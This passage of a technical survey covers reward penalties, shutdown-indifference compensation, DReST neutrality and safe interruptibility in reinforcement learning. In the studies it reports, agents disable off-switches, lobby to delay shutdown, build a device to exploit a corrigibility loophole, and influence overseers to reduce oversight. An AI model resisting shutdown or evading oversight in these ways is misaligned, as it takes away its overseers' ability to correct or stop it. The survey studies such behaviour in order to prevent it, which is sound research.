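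The agent incurs a penalty even when it reaches the goal harmlessly, because reaching the goal ends the episode and the agent can then earn nothing more from any auxiliary reward. The sum of the differences in auxiliary value equals the scale that divides it, so the penalty is λ. With the default λ of 0.67, a goal worth 1 yields 0.33, and with λ above 1 the agent never enters the goal.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, including the box puzzle and one where the agent could disable its off-switch. The AUP agent behaved as intended in all five. An agent using relative reachability with an inaction baseline failed two, disabling its off-switch in one and returning a rescued vase to the conveyor belt in the other. Relative reachability penalises only lost abilities, so it doesn't penalise avoiding shutdown, which loses none. AUP also penalises gains. The researchers expected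 relative reachability to pass too if it used AUP's baseline and counted gains.

The successful AUP agent planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model. A version that learned only from experience disabled the switch, because comparing one step of action with one step of inaction misses most of a delayed effect. Some later designs, such as the one in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), still count only losses.

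Larger worlds make the auxiliary values harder to learn. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a game with billions of states. They trained a network to compress the agent's observations into one number, which served as the only auxiliary reward. Then they trained the auxiliary Q-network for a million steps and froze it for the remaining 3.9 million, while the penalty weight λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. Any errors in the frozen network stayed in the reward, and their weight grew a hundredfold.

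On four tasks, agents trained with AUP caused 28%, 39%, 63% and about 75% as many side effects as an agent trained without a penalty. More complex auxiliary rewards generally led to more side effects, presumably because the agent learned their values poorly.

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) replace the auxiliary values with scores from any set of overseers. They subtract the penalty only when the agent chooses an action, so the agent's own score does not include the penalty.

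A penalty can reduce success along with harm. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) penalised language-model agents for granting favours that harmed an absent team. Among favours set up as traps, the share that caused harm fell from 43.9% to 24.1%. The share of favours granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the success rate of those asking for help fell by seven points. A single score combining success and harm would not show how much of a change came from each.

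### Constraints and moving multipliers

With a fixed λ, the designer has to decide in advance how many deliveries a vase is worth. Constrained reinforcement learning starts from a limit instead, such as one broken vase in ten trips, and adjusts λ during training until the agent keeps to it. The agent maximises its expected reward J_R subject to an expected cost J_C of at most d. The usual method turns this into a single objective,

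J_R − λ(J_C − d)

where λ is called a Lagrange multiplier. After each round of training, the program updates it:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes adjusting the penalty weight λ as the agent learns as often the most practical way to train constrained policies. When the agent exceeds the limit, λ rises and harm is penalized more heavily. λ falls when the agent stays below the limit.

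Suppose route B is closed, so the robot has to take route A, where it breaks 0.5 vases per trip. The limit is 0.1 and η is 1, so λ rises by 0.4 after each round, going from 4 to 8 in ten rounds. The estimate for route A falls from 9 − 0.5 × 4 = 7 to 9 − 0.5 × 8 = 5, although the robot still delivers 90% of its parcels and breaks a vase on half its trips. An overseer who divides the estimate by ten would think the success rate had dropped from 70% to 50%.

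If route B reopens, the robot takes it and λ falls by 0.1 per round. At λ = 2 both routes are worth 8, and below that the robot prefers route A. It ends up taking route B about four times for each time it takes route A, which keeps the average at the limit of one broken vase in ten trips. The multiplier λ keeps changing, so the robot's estimate for route A keeps changing too.

The swings can be larger in practice because the critic takes time to adjust to changes in λ. In *Balancing Constraints and Rewards with Meta-Gradient D4PG* (2020), the critic learns from r − λc while a separate loss updates λ, so each change in λ changes what the critic should output. Suppose λ jumps from 4 to 8 and the critic moves a tenth of the way toward each new result. After ten more trips on route A, its estimate averages 5.7, although the correct value has been 5 since the jump. An overseer who knows the current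 λ would still misread this estimate, because it partly reflects the old λ.

Researchers have tried to steady the multiplier:

- *Improving Sample Complexity of Critic-Actor Algorithms* (2025) defines the value as a function of both the policy and the multipliers, and uses different step sizes to update each part.
- In *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), frequent updates based on data from older policies made the multipliers overshoot.
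- *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a second penalty factor that responds to violations at once, to make up for the multiplier's delay.
- *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) adjusts the multiplier with a controller from engineering that estimates disturbances and compensates for them.

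A steadier multiplier makes the value estimate steadier, but the estimate still combines success and harm in one number. Many systems avoid this by using separate critics for reward and cost, which a later section covers.

### Penalty weights and critic error

Penalties can also make the critic's objective harder to learn. Zhang, Wang and Gao (2026), in *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control*, measured this in simulated robots that had to reach a position and stay there. The penalty was the squared speed times a weight. They trained agents with a weight of 0, with a weight of 1, and with a weight of 1 and the squared speed capped at 4.

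| Robot | Penalty weight | Average return the critic had to predict | Critic's mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendubot (two-link pendulum) | 0 | 31.9 | 320 |
| Pendubot | 1 | −928 | 26,500,000 |
| Pendubot | 1, capped | −245 | 1,040 |
| Franka (robot arm) | 0 | 94.5 | 0.495 |
| Franka | 1 | −819 | 1,090 |
| Franka | 1, capped | −99.2 | 149 |

Part of the increase in error reflects returns of larger magnitude. Dividing the square root of each error by the magnitude of the average return roughly corrects for this. Without the cap, this ratio rises from 0.56 to 5.5 for the Pendubot and from 0.007 to 0.04 for the Franka arm. The cap lowers the Pendubot's ratio to 0.13 but raises the Franka arm's to 0.12, even though it reduces the arm's absolute error.

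In the uncapped Pendubot runs, the lowest returns averaged about −3 million. Critics usually learn by minimising squared error, so a few returns this extreme can dominate training. Penalties for rare, serious accidents could have the same effect, but this experiment did not test that because it penalised speed rather than harm. The error figures also come from a single random seed. With the uncapped penalty, the Pendubot stayed at its target for 0.018 seconds, compared with 6.87 seconds without a penalty.

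### Auxiliary rewards and auxiliary losses

Designers also add terms that help an agent explore or learn useful features. These terms change the quantity the critic predicts if they are part of the reward, but affect only the critic's accuracy if they are a separate loss on network layers that the critic shares.

An exploration bonus is an auxiliary reward. Suppose the delivery robot earns a bonus of 1/n on its nth trip along route A. On the first trip the bonus is 1, which raises the route's value to 10, the same as if delivery were certain. By the hundredth trip the bonus is 0.01 and the value is 9.01. The distortion fades as the route becomes familiar, so the estimates are most inflated for the routes the robot knows least about.

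Exploration terms can also be negative. In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026), a penalty weighted at 1/40 of the success reward made a language-model agent revisit places less often and find its target object more often. If an agent is certain to succeed but incurs ten penalties of that size on the way, a perfect critic that ignores discounting values its starting state at 75% of the success reward.

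Now suppose the robot's network also learns to predict the next camera image, using the same layers as the critic. The total loss is

L = (y − V̂(s))² + k·L_image

where y is the return that the critic should predict and k is the weight of the image loss. The image loss is not part of y, so the correct value of route A is still 9. Image prediction may help the shared layers recognise roads and obstacles sooner, which reduces the critic's error. In a small network, it may instead take up capacity that the critic needs. Either way, the effect is on estimation error, which a larger network or more training may reduce. An exploration bonus shifts the estimate even if the critic learns perfectly.

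The same choice arises with safety filters, which replace an agent's unsafe actions with safe ones. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) compares several ways to discourage the agent from relying on the filter. Designers often subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter replaces an action, which changes the objective and therefore what the critic predicts. They can instead add a term to the policy's loss, or train a separate critic for the penalty. The main critic can then keep predicting the original reward, although its values will change as the policy does. KL penalties can likewise go into either the reward or the loss.

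A term in the critic's own loss is different because it can be designed to push the estimate away from the correct value. *Q-Learning with Scalar Adjoint Matching* (2026) adds a term that lowers the estimates of actions the current policy would choose, relative to actions in the recorded data. The reward stays the same, but the critic is no longer trained to predict it exactly.

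## Indifference terms: compensation for being shut down or changed

An indifference term removes an agent's reason to cause or prevent an event such as its own shutdown. It usually does this by compensating the agent for the value it would lose when someone stops it. A perfect critic then outputs the value the agent would have if nobody ever stopped it, no matter how often people do. Expecting to be stopped therefore doesn't change the estimate, whereas a penalty for harm lowers the estimate when the agent expects harm.

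### Why the compensation has to match the loss

An agent that earns its reward by finishing a task loses reward when someone stops it, so it has a reason to keep people away from the stop button. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes a person ready to detonate explosives and destroy an AI at the first hint that it is turning against people. A very capable AI would take control of the detonator first. Armstrong wanted to make the AI indifferent to the explosion and change nothing else about its goals. Disabling the explosives would then only complicate its plans, because it would value an explosion as highly as success. To use this method, designers must be able to modify the function that scores the AI's goals, but they don't need to understand those goals.

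In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues studied the same problem with a shutdown button. They wanted an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, tries neither to prevent nor to cause a press, builds only machines that also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise pursues its normal goal.

A fixed reward for shutting down does not keep an agent indifferent, because the compensation has to match the agent's value in each state. In the delivery example, route A is worth 9. If the robot gets 0 for being stopped, it gains by blocking the button. If it gets 10, it gains by getting someone to press the button, and Soares and colleagues warn that such an agent might deliberately cause harm to make that happen. A reward of 9 makes the robot indifferent at the depot, but the reward has to be 10 on the bridge, where delivery is certain, and 5 in the side street, where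 the robot delivers half the time.

### The value if nobody presses the button

Suppose an action leads to a press with probability p. Let V_N be the agent's value if nobody presses the button, and V_S its value after a press, when only the shutdown reward counts. Soares and colleagues add a correction to the shutdown reward:

f = V_N − V_S

The agent's average value over both cases is then

(1 − p)V_N + p(V_S + V_N − V_S) = V_N

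The agent's expected value no longer depends on p or V_S, so the agent has no reason to make a press more or less likely.

Suppose someone stops the robot on half of its trips along route A, and a stopped robot delivers nothing. The compensation for being stopped is 9, so the robot's estimate is 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 9 = 9, but the expected delivery value is only 0.5 × 9 = 4.5. The distortion of 4.5 is the robot's expected compensation and is part of the objective gap.

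| Chance of a press on route A | Trips that end in a delivery | Compensated estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 9 |
| 50% | 45% | 9 |
| 90% | 9% | 9 |

Compensation can also change which route the robot takes. Route B, where nobody stops the robot, is worth 8. Without compensation, route A is worth 4.5, so the robot takes route B and delivers 80% of its parcels. With compensation, it takes route A and delivers 45%. The designer accepts this loss because, without compensation, the robot would be avoiding the places where people can stop it.

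To correct the estimate, an overseer needs to know how often people press the button and what happens afterwards. If a courier picks up the parcels of stopped robots and delivers half of them, the true value of route A is 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 5 = 7, while the robot's estimate is still 9.

Armstrong's original version works on whole possible futures. Take all the futures that share one history up to some random event, such as a quantum measurement that sets off the explosives. Let U(E₁) be the agent's average utility in the futures where the event happens, and U(E₀) its average where it does not. The modified utility of a future ω in which the event happens is

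v(ω) = u(ω) − U(E₁) + U(E₀)

Averaging over those futures turns u(ω) into U(E₁), which cancels and leaves U(E₀). Armstrong suggests using this equality as a check. People with a rough, understandable version of the agent's utility function can verify that its average is the same with and without the event. If it is, the indifference works, and no one can tell from the agent's estimate whether the event will happen.

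The same method can help when an agent's goal changes. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describe a robot whose job is to give wristbands to adults at a concert and later serve drinks to anyone wearing one. At the door, it loses 1 each time it asks for identification and 1 if a human check finds a wrong decision, which happens rarely. At the bar, it earns 1 for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. A robot that maximises the sum of these rewards gives everyone a wristband and averages 0.99 per guest, whereas judging guests honestly by their looks would average about 0.50.

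The designers can instead give the robot a correction when it moves from the door to the bar. The correction adds the value the robot could still have earned under the door reward and subtracts the value it expects to earn at the bar. The bar reward then cancels out, so the robot judges guests honestly. A perfect estimate at the door would now be −0.003 per guest, the expected loss from wrong decisions, although the robot later earns about 0.5 per guest at the bar. Compensation therefore puts this robot's estimate below what it achieves, whereas it put the delivery robot's estimate above.

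### Effective disbelief

Armstrong and O'Rourke also give a simpler method for an event Z that the agent cannot make more or less likely. The designer pays a fixed reward c if Z happens and the usual reward R if it does not. Calling this combined reward R′, the agent's value is

V(R′) = c·P(Z) + P(not Z)·V(R given not Z)

The agent cannot affect c, P(Z) or P(not Z), so it can only maximise the last factor. It therefore makes the same choices as an agent that is certain Z will never happen. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this effective disbelief and compare it to betting on a coin. Someone who is sure the coin will land tails will bet on tails at any odds. So will someone who knows the coin is fair but receives the same fixed amount on heads whatever they bet.

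Suppose a storm hits the delivery area on 20% of days, and the robot earns 0 on those days whatever it does. On other days route A is worth 9, so the estimate for route A is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 9 = 7.2. An overseer who knows c and the chance of a storm can subtract the first term and divide by 0.8 to recover the 9, which is the route's value only on days without a storm.

| Deliveries that succeed in a storm | True value of route A | Estimate |
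|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 80% | 8.8 | 7.2 |
| 100% | 9.2 | 7.2 |

The reward on stormy days does not depend on deliveries, so an overseer cannot tell these three cases apart by any rescaling. Without separate data on how the robot does in storms, the overseer can only work out that the true value lies between 7.2 and 9.2. With potential-based shaping, an overseer can recover the forecast exactly by adding the potential back.

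The fixed compensation works only because the robot cannot affect the weather. The robot can avoid the stop button on route A by taking route B, so fixed compensation for a button press would give it a reason to seek or avoid being stopped.

When the agent makes decisions, it ignores whatever its estimate leaves out. Soares and colleagues proved that their compensated agent will accept any improvement to its normal task, however small, even if this ruins its ability to shut down properly. Losing that ability lowers V_S, but the compensation rises by the same amount. For example, an agent that writes software for heavy machinery will not spend any time making the machines obey a stop command.

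### The car factory

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) tests compensation in a simulated car factory. The agent runs the factory for 25 steps and can build ten cars in each. A petrol car earns 2 and an electric car earns 1, until people decide that petrol cars are harmful and press a button. After that, a petrol car earns −2, so the agent switches to electric cars. The press comes after step 6 unless the agent interferes, which it can do by building nine cars instead of ten and using the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press.

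Without compensation, the agent lobbied to delay the button press. When one step of lobbying could delay the press by two steps or more, the agent could postpone it indefinitely. Holtman then added a correction at the moment of the press, equal to the value of continuing under the old reward minus the value of continuing under the new one. With this correction, the agent never lobbied, however much lobbying power it had. It built petrol cars for six steps and electric cars for the other 19.

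Holtman's discount factor is 0.9. If the press never came, the factory would earn 20 at every step, which is worth

20 × (1 − 0.9²⁵) / (1 − 0.9) ≈ 186

This is the compensated agent's estimate at the start. The factory really earns 20 for six steps and 10 for the next 19:

20 × (1 − 0.9⁶) / 0.1 + 0.9⁶ × 10 × (1 − 0.9¹⁹) / 0.1 ≈ 94 + 46 = 140

The difference of 46 is the discounted compensation. When the button is pressed, 19 steps of making petrol cars would be worth 173 and 19 steps of making electric cars are worth 86.5, so the agent receives the remaining 86.5 as compensation. Discounting this by six steps gives 46.

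| Moment | Compensated estimate | Value of the cars still to come |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 186 | 140 |
| Before step 6 | 176 | 98 |
| At the press, before step 7 | 173 | 86.5 |
| Before step 8 | 85 | 85 |

The estimate barely changes as the press approaches and is still 173 at the press. One step later it drops to 85, because the agent has received its compensation and only the ordinary reward for electric cars remains. The factory does nothing different between steps 7 and 8. An overseer who plots the estimate would see a collapse, but this is when the estimate becomes an accurate forecast. Before the press, it gives the value of a future that will not happen.

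The distortion also affects investment. In another of Holtman's simulations, the agent could stop production for one step to double the factory's capacity for petrol cars. It made this investment even at step 6, just before the press, and never used the new capacity. With the figures above, the investment raises the estimate before step 6 from 176 to about 311, since 19 steps at 40 per step would be worth 346 at the press. But it lowers the true value of the cars still to come from 98 to 78, because the factory builds nothing in step 6.

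The agent also neglected what it would need after the press. In one version, a physical process would disable electric car production at step 10, and the agent could prevent this at step 3 by giving up one petrol car. The compensated agent did not, and production stopped. Holtman then added a penalty of 10,000 whenever the value of continuing under the new reward would fall below 5, and the agent prevented the breakdown. The penalty puts a little information about what happens after a press back into the agent's value estimate. Unless the estimate includes the penalty, the agent expects to achieve at least a minimum after a press.

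The agent's calculations contain an exact prediction of when the button will be pressed, so Holtman warns that it is "not completely accurate" to say the agent believes this will never happen. In some cases the prediction affects what the agent does. For instance, as long as there is some chance of a press, the agent protects the part of its reward that applies after a press from being changed. It would have no reason to do this if it were certain that no press would ever come. An overseer who asked the agent when it expects a press could in principle get a correct answer, even though its value estimate ignores the press.

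### Compensation from the agent's own estimates

People usually can't work out the right compensation in advance, because it depends on the agent's value when someone presses the button. Holtman credits Armstrong's earlier work with the idea of letting the agent calculate the compensation. The agent's own estimates then become part of its reward, as in Turner and colleagues' side-effect penalties.

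An agent is indifferent to a press when the compensation equals what it expects to lose, even if that expectation is wrong. Suppose the delivery robot wrongly believes that route A succeeds 95% of the time, so it values the route at 9.5. If the compensation is also 9.5, the robot is indifferent to a press. If an overseer corrects the compensation to the true value of 9, the robot expects to lose 0.5 from each press and has a small reason to prevent one. This is why Armstrong and O'Rourke insist that designers calculate the compensation with the agent's model of the world, even where that model is wrong.

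Compensation can also slow learning. Suppose the critic's estimate for route A starts at 5 and moves a tenth of the way toward each result. When nobody presses the button, the result is a real delivery or failure, which pulls the estimate toward 9. When someone does press it, the robot receives its current estimate as compensation, so the error is zero and the estimate doesn't change. With no presses, the average error halves in about seven trips. With presses on half of all trips, it takes about 14, and with presses on 99%, about 690. If someone presses on every trip, the estimate stays at 5. Some learning rules avoid this problem because they need no compensation.

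Armstrong foresaw a related problem. If the agent becomes certain that the event will happen, the average over futures where it does not happen becomes zero divided by zero. He proposed using an event that stays unpredictable, such as a quantum measurement. Holtman hit this problem when simulating the correction from Soares and colleagues, because the simulated agent knew exactly when the button would be pressed. Replacing the undefined value with 0 made the agent lobby again.

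Holtman also tried a version that calculated the compensation from the step just before the press. If the agent had built nine petrol cars in that step, the correction counted them at 2 each under the old reward and at −2 each under the new one. The difference gave the agent an unearned bonus of 36. An agent with enough lobbying power lobbied for an earlier press to collect the bonus sooner. The final version avoids this by counting only what would happen from the press onward.

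The choice of starting point matters for gambling too. The correction from Soares and colleagues sets the agent's value to its average over the cases where nobody presses the button. The agent can raise this average by making sure the button gets pressed in the bad cases. In their example, a coin is worth 10 if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. If the agent first builds an arm that presses the button on tails, every case without a press is heads, and the agent's value becomes 10. The coin still lands heads half the time, so the average result is 5.

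Holtman gave agents a similar gamble. A win produced 20 cars, while a loss produced none and made an arm press the button. Holtman tested win probabilities from 30% to 70%. An agent with no correction gambled only at 70%, and an agent with the correction from Soares and colleagues gambled at every probability. An agent with Holtman's correction refused at 30% and 40%, was indifferent at 50%, and gambled at 60% and 70%. By the time the arm presses the button, this agent has already lost the gamble, and the compensation does not make up for that loss.

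Even Holtman's first design had a loophole. An agent could build a device that detects which reward function is running and sabotages electric car production only if the agent has just the new reward function. The real agent keeps its combined reward function, so the device would never sabotage the real factory, but it would lower the calculated value that the design subtracts. If that value fell from 86.5 to 0, the agent's value at the button press would rise from 173 to about 260, with no change in the cars it builds. In the simulation, the agent built the device and then lobbied for an earlier press. Holtman notes that a less capable agent might do the same with a device that works only in its own flawed model. A revised design closes the loophole by keeping the agent's reward function the same in both calculations.

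Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe the corrected reward, which they call a pseudo-reward, as unstable because the agent neither gains nor loses by deleting the correction. Suppose a stopped robot expects to earn 5 from its new task of returning to the depot. The correction is 9 − 5 = 4, which brings the total to 9. If the robot deleted the correction and kept its original goal, it would also expect 9.

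Their proposed fix is to subtract slightly less than the full value of the new task:

C = V*(R) − (1 − ε)·V(R′)

The total after a stop becomes V*(R) + ε·V(R′), where R is the old reward, R′ is the new one, and ε is a small positive number. With ε = 0.01, the robot expects 9.05 after a stop, so it has a small reason to keep the correction and do the new task well. It also has a small reason to seek a stop, since it would give up any amount of reward below 0.05 to get one. If the button is pressed on half of all trips, the robot's value estimate rises only from 9 to 9.025.

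Holtman tried a different compromise in the car factory, giving the agent only 90% of the correction. This lowered the agent's value at the button press from about 173 to 164. The agent now gave some weight to what happened after the press, and it avoided building a second production line that nobody could stop. But it also had a weak reason to lobby against the press, and in the simulation it did. In both designs, an agent that cares a little about what happens after a stop also has some preference about whether it is stopped.

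### Rewards for neutrality about run length

Compensation makes up for the value an agent loses when it is stopped. Another approach trains the agent to have no preference about how long it runs. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) proposed a reward for this, called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST), and tested it on simple agents in small grid puzzles. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the tests to neural networks and language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*.

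In these puzzles the agent collects coins before a shutdown, and it can press a button to delay the shutdown. It plays the same puzzle many times in a row and cannot remember its earlier choices. The reward for collecting a coin of value c is

r(c) = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) · (c/m)

where i is the number of the current run, k is the number of possible run lengths, a is how often the agent has already chosen the current length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. The value m is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length. The factor with λ makes a length less rewarding the more often the agent has chosen it. Since the agent cannot remember what it chose before, it does best by choosing at random. Thornley and colleagues proved that the best policies under this reward choose every length equally often and collect as much as possible within each.

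Both parts of the formula change the scale of the value estimate. Suppose the agent can collect a coin worth 2 in a short run or one worth 4 in a long run. Dividing by m turns both values into 1, so the estimate no longer shows which run yields more. It measures the share of available coins the agent collects, and the same share can mean different totals. An agent that splits its runs evenly between short and long might always get the coin in short runs and get it half the time in long ones, or the reverse. The estimate is 0.75 either way, but the agent collects an average of 2 per run in the first case and 2.5 in the second.

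The other factor depends on a history the agent cannot observe. With Cullen and colleagues' settings of λ = 0.9 and 32 runs, an agent that always chose the short length would earn 1 for its coin in the first run but only about 0.2 in the last. A critic that is given the same puzzle each time can only learn the average, about 0.5, even though the agent collects every available coin. Switching to the long length in one randomly chosen run would earn about 2.5 on average. If the agent then shifts toward long runs, these values reverse. For an agent that chooses at random, the factor averages between 1 and 1.04, so the estimate settles near the share of coins it collects. Cullen and colleagues had expected that critics' values might oscillate this way and make training unstable.

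Training still worked with PPO and A2C, two standard methods that train a policy alongside a critic. The agents were tested on new puzzles for usefulness and neutrality. Usefulness is the expected share of coins collected for the chosen length. Neutrality measures how evenly the agent chooses between lengths, and it ranges from 0 to 1 when there are two lengths.

| Agent | Usefulness | Neutrality |
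|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.667 | 0 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.635 | 0 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ordinary reward | 1.000 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, DReST | 1.000 | 0.966 |

Cullen and colleagues suspect that DReST improved usefulness because random choices reduce overfitting to the training puzzles. When the language model answered multiple-choice questions about similar puzzles, it chose the best long run 436 times in 1,000 and the best short run the other 564 times. In a further test, the model could earn a higher expected reward by influencing a human overseer in a way that reduced oversight. It did so 47% of the time, compared with 91% for a model trained on the ordinary reward.

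Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that this approach sacrifices too much performance. Longer runs are often better because the agent can do more good in them, and a neutral agent ignores this. In the puzzle with coins worth 2 and 4, an ordinary agent always collects 4, while a neutral one averages 3. If the second coin were worth 400, the neutral agent would average 201 and still have a perfect usefulness score of 1. Thorstad points out that this loss can grow without limit. With two equally likely lengths, however, it is never more than half of what the better length offers.

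Cullen and colleagues had already acknowledged that expected coins fits the ordinary meaning of usefulness better. They rejected that measure because an agent that maximised it would always choose the longer run in such puzzles, and agents with a preference about run length may resist shutdown. They also argue that the loss need not carry over to less predictable settings, where an agent cannot simply pick how long it runs. They expect neutral agents in those settings to follow a principle called Neutrality+, which means acting as if they cannot change their chances of being shut down at each moment. Such agents would still plan ahead and work toward their goals. Cullen and colleagues have not yet tested whether agents trained with DReST behave this way.

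Under Neutrality+, an agent compares options by adding up their expected utility for each possible run length, without weighting the lengths by probability. If the delivery robot gets 0 in a shortened run and 9 in a full one, the sum is 9 whether the chance of a stop is 10% or 90%. An overseer would have to estimate that chance separately, as with a compensated agent.

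## Learning methods that leave interruptions out of the estimate

Some agents need no compensation for being interrupted, because their learning rule doesn't treat an interruption as a loss. Q-learning, the main example, estimates what each action is worth if the agent makes every later choice itself, even when an overseer often takes over during training. The agent therefore has no reason to avoid the overseer, but its estimate is too high whenever interventions reduce its reward.

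### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. If each trip counts as one choice, these interventions lower the average value of going outside to 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors even though the reward is correct.

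Their solution is to treat an interruption as a change in the agent's action, not as an event in the world. During an interruption, a separate policy π_INT chooses the actions instead of the agent's own policy π. The probability of action a in state s is then

θ·I(s)·π_INT(a|s) + (1 − θ·I(s))·π(a|s)

where I(s) is the probability that state s calls for an interruption and θ limits how often one takes effect. An agent is safely interruptible if, despite interruptions during training, it eventually learns to act as well as possible on the assumption that nobody will ever interrupt it again.

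Suppose the delivery robot's route A passes a checkpoint, where an overseer makes it stop on half of its trips. A stopped robot delivers nothing, so at the checkpoint driving on is worth 9 and stopping is worth 0. The estimate for route A at the depot depends on the learning rule:

- Q-learning uses the best value available at the checkpoint, whatever the robot does there, so its estimate is 9.
- SARSA uses the value of the action the robot really takes, which is 9 on half the trips and 0 on the rest, so its estimate is 4.5.
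- Safe SARSA, a variant that Orseau and Armstrong propose, draws an action from the robot's own policy and uses its value, even if the overseer forces a different action. Its estimate is 9.

The true average is 4.5, so SARSA's forecast is accurate. But a SARSA robot switches to route B, which is worth 8 and has no checkpoint, while a Q-learning robot stays on route A. Both robots train on the task reward itself, so there is no objective gap. The Q-learning robot's distortion of 4.5 is entirely a policy-and-world gap, because its estimate is calculated as if the robot made every choice, when the overseer makes some of them.

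Orseau and Armstrong use a similar example, with γ = 0.5, to prove that SARSA is not safely interruptible. The agent can stay where it is and earn 0.9 per step, for a value of 1.8, or move through a second state and earn 1 per step, for a value of 2 without interruptions. If an overseer interrupts the agent in the second state at least half the time, the value of moving is no more than 1.75, so SARSA learns to stay.

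The proof requires bounded rewards and that every state be reachable from every other, in addition to the usual conditions for Q-learning. The agent cannot keep trying every action if the overseer always intervenes, so θ must stay below 1 during training, although it can approach 1. In one schedule, after n visits to a state, the agent explores with probability 1/√n and θ is 1 − 1/√n. After 100 visits, the agent explores 10% of the time and θ is 90%. After 10,000 visits, the figures are 1% and 99%. The chance of exploring without interruption is then at least 1/n per visit. The sum of 1/n over endless visits is infinite, so the agent never stops trying each action.

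Learning can still be slow, as it can with compensation, because an interrupted trip provides no new information about the road beyond the checkpoint.

Armstrong (2017), in *Indifference and compensatory rewards*, relates this result to compensation. If people change an agent's reward from R₀ to R₁ and its policy from π₀ to π₁, the payment that keeps it indifferent is

V(R₀|π₀) − V(R₁|π₁)

where V is the agent's own valuation. An interruption changes only the policy, so R₀ and R₁ are the same. An off-policy agent's valuation does not depend on the policy it follows, so the two terms are equal and the compensation is zero. At the checkpoint, the Q-learning robot's value is 9 whether or not the overseer is about to stop it. The overseer still loses a delivery each time, but the robot's estimate doesn't include that loss.

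### Recording the right action

Leike and colleagues tested this prediction in an off-switch puzzle. The agent must cross a tile that freezes it half the time to reach a goal worth 50. A frozen agent loses 1 per step until the episode ends after 100 steps. The agent can take a slightly longer path to a button that disables the mechanism. A2C, an on-policy algorithm, learned to press the button, while Rainbow, which is based on Q-learning, ignored the interruptions.

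If the direct path takes ten steps, reaching the goal earns 40 and being frozen earns −100, so the average return is −30. Without discounting, a perfect Q-learning estimate is 40.

Rainbow behaved this way only after the researchers changed their program to record the action the agent actually took rather than the one it had chosen. In the delivery robot example, if the record lists "drive on" when the overseer has forced a stop, every stopped trip counts as a failure of driving on. The Q-learning robot's estimate of the value of driving on then falls from 9 to 4.5, and the robot switches to route B.

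Leike and colleagues also made Rainbow learn from one step at a time. Many agents instead learn from the total of the actual rewards over several steps and an estimate of the rest. An interruption during those steps lowers the total, so the agent's value estimate includes some of the lost reward.

If people interrupt the robot by cutting its power or carrying it back to the depot, they change the state of the world and not just the robot's action. Q-learning then treats the interruption like a storm or a closed road, and the robot learns to avoid it.

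### What three learning rules converge to

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend the analysis beyond interruptions. Their model, the modified-action Markov decision process, adds one function to an ordinary decision problem:

P_A(a | π, s)

P_A is the probability that the agent executes action a in state s when its policy is π. Here π is the virtual policy, and the resulting pattern of executed actions is the empirical policy. The model covers overseers, fixed limits on what a robot may do, and damaged motors. Because P_A can depend on the whole policy, the model also covers an overseer who checks how the agent would act in other states.

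The three rules compared here all move Q(s, a) toward r + γQ(s′, a′) and differ only in the choice of the next action a′.

| Rule | Next action a′ | What the Q-values converge to |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best action | The best possible values if nothing modifies the agent's actions |
| Virtual SARSA | An action drawn from the virtual policy | The same values as Q-learning |
| Empirical SARSA | The action the agent executes | The true values of its policy, with all later modifications included |

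These results hold under the usual conditions for tabular Q-learning. Both forms of SARSA also require the policy to converge to choosing the actions with the highest estimated values.

Leike and colleagues attributed the difference between Q-learning and SARSA to Q-learning being off-policy and SARSA being on-policy. Virtual SARSA is a counterexample, since it is on-policy and still ignores modifications. An agent ignores modifications if its updates use the next action it would have chosen, and accounts for them if its updates use the next action it executes.

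Empirical SARSA also requires a stable solution to exist. In Langlois and Everitt's three-action example, an overseer replaces action 3 with action 2 only if the agent always chooses action 3. Action 1 is worth 2 and action 2 is worth −2. As long as the agent sometimes chooses other actions, action 3 is worth more than 2, so the agent learns to choose it more often. Once the agent always chooses action 3, the overseer intervenes and the value of action 3 drops to −0.8. Action 1 is now better, so the agent switches to it and the cycle starts again.

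Even when a stable solution exists, Q(s, a) is the value of executing action a, so it accounts for modifications to later actions but not to a itself.

### An agent that misjudges its own prospects

Langlois and Everitt built a small task, Simulation-Oversight, that shows how wrong these estimates can be. The agent first chooses whether to work in a simulation or in reality, but one time in ten it ends up in the other. It can then complete the task, exploit a flaw in the reward, or abort.

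| Place | Complete | Exploit | Abort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| Reality | 2 | 3 | −3 |

Whenever the agent enters reality, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor forces the real agent to abort.

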